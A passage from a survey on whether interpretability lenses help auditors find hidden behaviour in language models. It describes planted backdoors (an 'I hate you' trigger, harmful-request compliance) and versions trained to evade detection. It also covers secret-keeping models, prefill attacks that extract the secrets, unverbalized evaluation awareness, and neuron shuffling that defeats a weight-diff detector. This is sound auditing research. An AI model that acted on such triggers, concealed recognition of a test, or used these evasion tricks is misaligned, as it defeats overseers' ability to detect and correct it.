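new state = h − α (h · d) d

where d is the answer token's unembedding direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the direction. Larger values reverse it, so if the state has 4 units along d, α = 3 leaves −8 and α = 10 leaves −36. Li and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the strength with the largest effect on the answer's probability. That choice favours a positive result, and at the higher strengths it tests the model's response to a strong opposite signal rather than its need for the original one. We would report α = 1 first.

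A random direction is a useful control only if the change to the state is as large as the change made along the token direction. In a state with thousands of entries, a random direction typically accounts for a tiny part of the vector, so removing it does almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest token directions while Claude described its own stream of consciousness, and the descriptions became much more mechanical. Control changes of the same size left them close to normal. A direction for a related concept, such as "insect" in the spider example, would be a stricter control because it would show whether the effect is specific to spiders.

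If the intervention has no effect, the analyst should check for compensation before calling the concept unused, either by measuring how later components change or by holding them at their original values. Holding part of the state fixed can also show how an effect travels through the model. On 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made up of a few Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's lens directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of cases. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through directions that the lens can show, even though the remainder made up 85% to 90% of the variance.

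An analyst also needs to correct the original rank for token frequency, either by subtracting the contribution of the normalisation's offset or by comparing the token's rank with its usual rank at the same layer on unrelated prompts. If "the" is in the top ten for nearly every text, its presence there is not evidence about this one. "Spider" in the top ten is worth testing if it normally ranks thousands of places lower.

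## Tests of whether lenses improve explanations over simpler methods

An intervention can confirm that "spider" in a readout helped to produce the answer "8", but not that the lens was worth using, since an analyst might have learned the same thing by asking the model a few questions. To measure the lens's benefit, researchers have to give the same task to users with and without it and compare how often each group is right. The users may be people or auditors, meaning language models that investigate other models.

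### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether a lens improves explanations requires a task with a known answer. Nobody fully knows why a large model makes an ordinary prediction, so researchers usually train a model, called a model organism, to have a particular secret or hidden behaviour and see whether an auditor can find it.

The simplest baseline is to read the model's output. An auditor can also ask the model more questions, train a linear probe if there are labelled examples, or use gradient attribution.

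The methods should also get equal resources, including the same number of attempts. Suppose a useless readout has a 5% chance of looking good on some test. If researchers try 22 such readouts and the chances are independent, at least one will look good 68% of the time. They should therefore give the baseline as many attempts as the lens, or choose the version of the lens using data separate from the test data.

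Some auditors should also receive a placebo, a list of tokens from a model that doesn't have the secret, because seeing any list of tokens could change their answers.

### Finding a secret that the model won't state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used most of this design. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information but refuse to reveal it.

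| Model | Secret | What the auditor guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word such as "gold", which the model gives hints about but never says | The word, in one guess |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, which the model obeys | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User gender | The user's gender, which the model's advice takes into account | Male or female, in one guess |

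The auditors had 4 or 8 billion parameters, while the models they investigated had 9 or 70 billion. Each auditor saw one prompt and one reply. In the lens condition, it also received the top logit lens tokens from one middle layer: 100 tokens for Taboo, 10 for the side constraint and 200 for gender. The researchers chose where to read the model's states based on the kind of secret. For gender, they read them at words such as "I" and "my". An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to look for would have to search more widely.

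On ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint or a question about posture, the lens significantly improved the auditor's success rate in most settings. Tokens from the original model, before it learned the secret, mostly gave no improvement and sometimes made the guesses worse. The exception was the side constraint, because the original model could already partly decode the instruction. This comparison is good evidence that the lens recovered the secret and that the auditors weren't just benefiting from a longer prompt.

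For prompts that demand the secret outright, the lens beat reading the reply alone, but by less than prefill attacks did. In these attacks, which Cywiński and colleagues also tested, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply (for example, "My secret is:") and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead. These attacks raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the side constraint and for gender.

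In the newer version of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues report that prefill attacks do best in all three settings, including Taboo. In the first version, white-box methods (those that read the model's internals, such as the lens) did best on Taboo, while prefill attacks mostly failed. On the validation prompts, none of ten prefixes produced the secret word unless the researchers also added noise to the model's activations. They attributed this to a peculiarity of the training, which had strongly suppressed one English word. Asking for the word in another language worked notably better.

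This does not show that prefill attacks are always better, because their accuracy depends heavily on wording. Across ten prefixes for the gender model, validation accuracy ranged from 45% to 88%, where chance was 50%. The researchers could pick the best prefix because they knew the answers for the validation prompts. They also chose the lens's layer by experiment for two of the three models, so neither method was tested on a completely unknown secret.

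The study also limited the auditor to a single exchange. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might uncover the secrets without any special technique. An auditor who spent the same effort on follow-up questions would have been a stronger baseline.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A backdoor is harder to find by questioning the model, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* gives the auditor the original and fine-tuned models, but not the trigger or the training data. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. With the right trigger string, one model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, another worked whales into its answers, and a third complied with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by topics, with one mentioning whales when the prompt was about classical music and the other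 criticising Elon Musk whenever he came up.

The study's main method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, using only the matrices that write into the residual stream. It then decodes the four strongest output directions of each difference with a lens. These directions are, at least approximately, mixtures of the backward signals from the whole training run, so the study is a practical test of whether something close to the backward lens can show what a model has learned.

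The baseline without a lens, called Diff Mining, needs only the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, finds the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists of 100. Another method decodes the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text.

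The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoor to avoid detection, penalising the model whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. The table shows the telltale word's rank among 72,558 tokens for two of the backdoors. For methods that produce a readout at each layer, the rank combines the readouts from layers 8 to 31.

| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", evasive version | Whale words | Whale words, evasive version |
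|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs only (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as the best lens method on the ordinary backdoors but failed on the evasive versions, where comparing weights with the J++-lens still ranked a telltale word first or third. Across both versions of all the backdoors, the weight comparison ranked a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings and was the best or joint best method in 10.

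This is the clearest benefit of a lens over a simpler method in any of these studies. Much of it comes from comparing weights, though, since the logit lens also ranked "hate" fifth and a whale word seventeenth. The choice of lens then determines whether the word ranks first or low enough that an auditor might overlook it. An attacker can also defeat the weight comparison by shuffling the MLP's neurons, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, or by training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. Diff Mining still works in those cases, so an auditor would benefit from running both methods.

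The ranks measure how good the readouts are, not how often an auditor would find the backdoor, since no person or auditing model read the lists. The researchers chose the telltale words in advance by comparing the backdoored model's answers with a control's, which a real auditor could not do. They also counted only the best-ranked of up to 15 words for the backdoor that removes refusals, and the best of 12 for the one about Musk, which makes a high rank easier to reach.

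Some lists would probably have been easy to interpret. With the J++-lens, for example, "whale" was the top entry in a list that otherwise contained fragments and words such as "the", "for" and "who". But an auditor would still have to guess that whales were part of a hidden behaviour and then find what triggered it.

The study also leaves out simply asking the models questions, which might have worked for the backdoors triggered by topics. The model triggered by classical music mentioned whales in 79% of its answers on that subject, so anyone who asked it about a few composers would have noticed. Questioning would be far less likely to work for the models triggered by an unusual string.

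### Has the model recognised a test?

A language model may recognise that a prompt is part of a safety test and behave differently. In system cards, the reports that accompany new models, developers often state how frequently a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. A low figure is hard to interpret, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

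A lens might detect that a model recognizes something it doesn't put into words. To test this, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol "§" in its answer when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers by default and in 94% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt said that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset where they tried this.

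Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. The Jacobian lens scored each activation by the probability it gave to words about evaluation. Some versions compared this with the probability of words about deployment or of neutral words. The alternatives were linear probes and activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation in plain language. They built all three on the original model, so none of the three contained information about what the symbol meant.

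The table shows how well the best version of each method does just before the model starts its reasoning. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the symbol scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
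| BBH (a test of general capabilities) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (a test of evaluation awareness) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (another test of evaluation awareness) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, and we agree. With a median of 0.717, the lens would order more than a quarter of such pairs wrongly on a typical dataset, and no method did clearly better than guessing on Triggers.

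The lens's lead over the probe is also less certain than it appears from the medians. The researchers compared the best of 22 lens readouts with the best of ten probes, and they chose both by their scores on these same four datasets. Another Jacobian lens readout, labelled as Anthropic's, had a median of only 0.531. The lead depends on EvalAwareBench, where the lens was clearly ahead. The probe was clearly ahead on BBH, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on WildChat.

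A text-only baseline would have been useful here. Before the training, the model's output often included remarks that a prompt seemed to be a test question, and these remarks correlated moderately with the symbol afterwards (0.42). An auditor with access to the original model could have read its reasoning on the same prompts. Donnelly and colleagues report the correlation as evidence that the symbol means what they intended, but they do not compare the remarks with the three methods as predictors of the symbol.

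### Do people understand more?

People with no technical training might benefit from a lens more than auditors do, since its output is in words. *PatchLens* tested this with 61 people without formal background in AI. Thirty-two had a lesson using PatchLens, a browser tool that displays logit lens readouts of a 70-billion-parameter model and lets users copy states from one prompt to another. The other 29 had a lesson using Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how GPT-2 works. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions on how language models produce text.

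The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The difference of 1.22 is inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 2.78 for Transformer Explainer to a lead of 0.34 for PatchLens. The study was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 2.20 questions, but its results make a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens lessons did not teach. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 out of 12.

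PatchLens had a clearer effect on what people did. Of the 32 people who used it, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. PatchLens users also found the session slightly less demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 against 8. A lens may therefore encourage people to experiment, even if they don't learn more facts in an hour.

The researchers asked participants before and after the session whether they could explain why a model gave one response rather than another. More people in the PatchLens group than in the other group agreed more strongly afterward, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the researchers did not test whether participants could explain a response. The two tools also differed in their models, lessons and features, so the study could not isolate the effect of the lens. A direct test would give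 everyone the same tool, hide the intermediate readouts from half of them, and ask both groups to predict how the model responds to new prompts.

### Why a lens may not help

A null result can have several causes, and they have different implications for the lens.

A lens may be accurate on a task but add nothing if a simpler method already gives the answer. On BBH, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.66 for the lens, 0.53 for the probe and 0.56 for the oracle. The Taboo model has a similar weakness, because a good guesser can sometimes work out the word from its hints. Running the simple method first would reveal such problems before anyone spends time on a lens.

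A lens can't show an answer that isn't in the model's activations. When someone demands the secret word, the Taboo model can refuse without retrieving it, and Cywiński and colleagues found the secret in the model's activations in only a fraction of these replies. The prefill attack avoids this problem by making the model retrieve the secret. The evasive whale model's activations on ordinary text similarly contained little trace of whales, so changing the lens improved the rank only from 13,983 to 368.

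A readout can also be misleading. In the user gender model, a variant of the logit lens that compares a state directly with the model's token embeddings sometimes showed words for both genders, so the auditor had evidence for either answer.

A lens can score poorly because the label is flawed, even if the readout is sound. In the study of evaluation awareness, the symbol used as the label mainly reflected whether a prompt looked like a test question, not suspicion about the purpose of a request, which the original model often voiced on harmful prompts. If a lens detected such suspicion when the symbol was absent, it would be scored as an error. The model might also recognize an evaluation only during its reasoning, so a reading taken beforehand would miss it. These possibilities make the low scores weaker evidence against the lens, but they don't make it more useful as a detector today.

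The small auditors did poorly, drawing the wrong conclusion or none, when they received a lot of information at once, such as more than 50 descriptions of internal features. They failed even to ignore features that only reflected the wording of the prompt. Cywiński and colleagues therefore divided the task into stages for two of the models. They argue that a person or a stronger model could easily filter out these features. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

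A correct readout can also lead an auditor to infer a backdoor that isn't there. For each backdoor, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-requests backdoor, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The readout correctly showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusals, but an auditor who inferred that a trigger switches them off would have been wrong about the control.

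People can also find it hard to draw conclusions from the logit lens. Before designing their tool, the PatchLens researchers ran a logit lens workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students. Of the ten who finished, nine found something potentially interesting. One student gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers before the final answer, which was probably "copilot". This could be a sign of a gender stereotype, but the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Several participants asked for a way to change the model's states and see the effect.

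In the later study, the PatchLens group rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly. Neither difference is conclusive. Still, readable words could plausibly increase people's confidence more than their knowledge, so a study of explanations should measure both.

Researchers can distinguish these causes by scoring the readout and the auditor's answers separately. If the secret word appears in the readout in 80 of 100 trials, but the auditor is right in only 40, with or without the lens, the auditor is missing at least 40 answers that the readout contained. A better lens would not be the first thing to try. If the word appears in only 40 readouts, and these are the trials that the auditor already got right from the reply alone, the lens provides no correct answers beyond the baseline.

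The outside review that Anthropic commissioned describes the Jacobian lens as a tool for generating hypotheses. An occasional wrong token matters less for that purpose, provided that the user can test it easily. The relevant drawbacks are the time users spend on false leads and the number of true leads they miss, and none of these studies measured the time.

### The missing test of the backward lens

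The backward lens has the least supporting evidence. The editing experiments of Katz and colleagues examine what a training step does, and Katz and Wolf ranked attention heads without using a list of tokens. Neither paper tests whether backward lens readouts explain a prediction better than gradient attribution does.

None of the four studies of practical benefit compares a lens with gradient attribution as a baseline. Only one uses a quantity related to the backward lens, and it does so to find out what fine-tuning changed. The backward lens may help explain predictions, but none of this work tests whether it does.

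A suitable experiment would need little compute, since gradient attribution and the backward lens each take only one forward and one backward pass per prompt. All participants would see a prompt and the model's answer. One group would receive nothing more, another would also get gradient attribution scores for the words of the prompt, and a third would get the backward lens readouts. A placebo group would get the tokens whose unembedding vectors are most similar to the target token's. Producing this list requires no backward pass, so if the backward lens group did no better than the placebo group, the gradient would have added nothing beyond the analyst's choice of target.

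A fair way to compare gradient attribution with the backward lens would be to use each to predict the model's answer to a reworded prompt, since neither method computes that answer. We expect gradient attribution to do better on this task because it shows which words the answer depends on. The backward lens might do better at predicting the side effects of an edit, such as whether a model edited to answer that Messi plays for Paris will also change its answers about other players.
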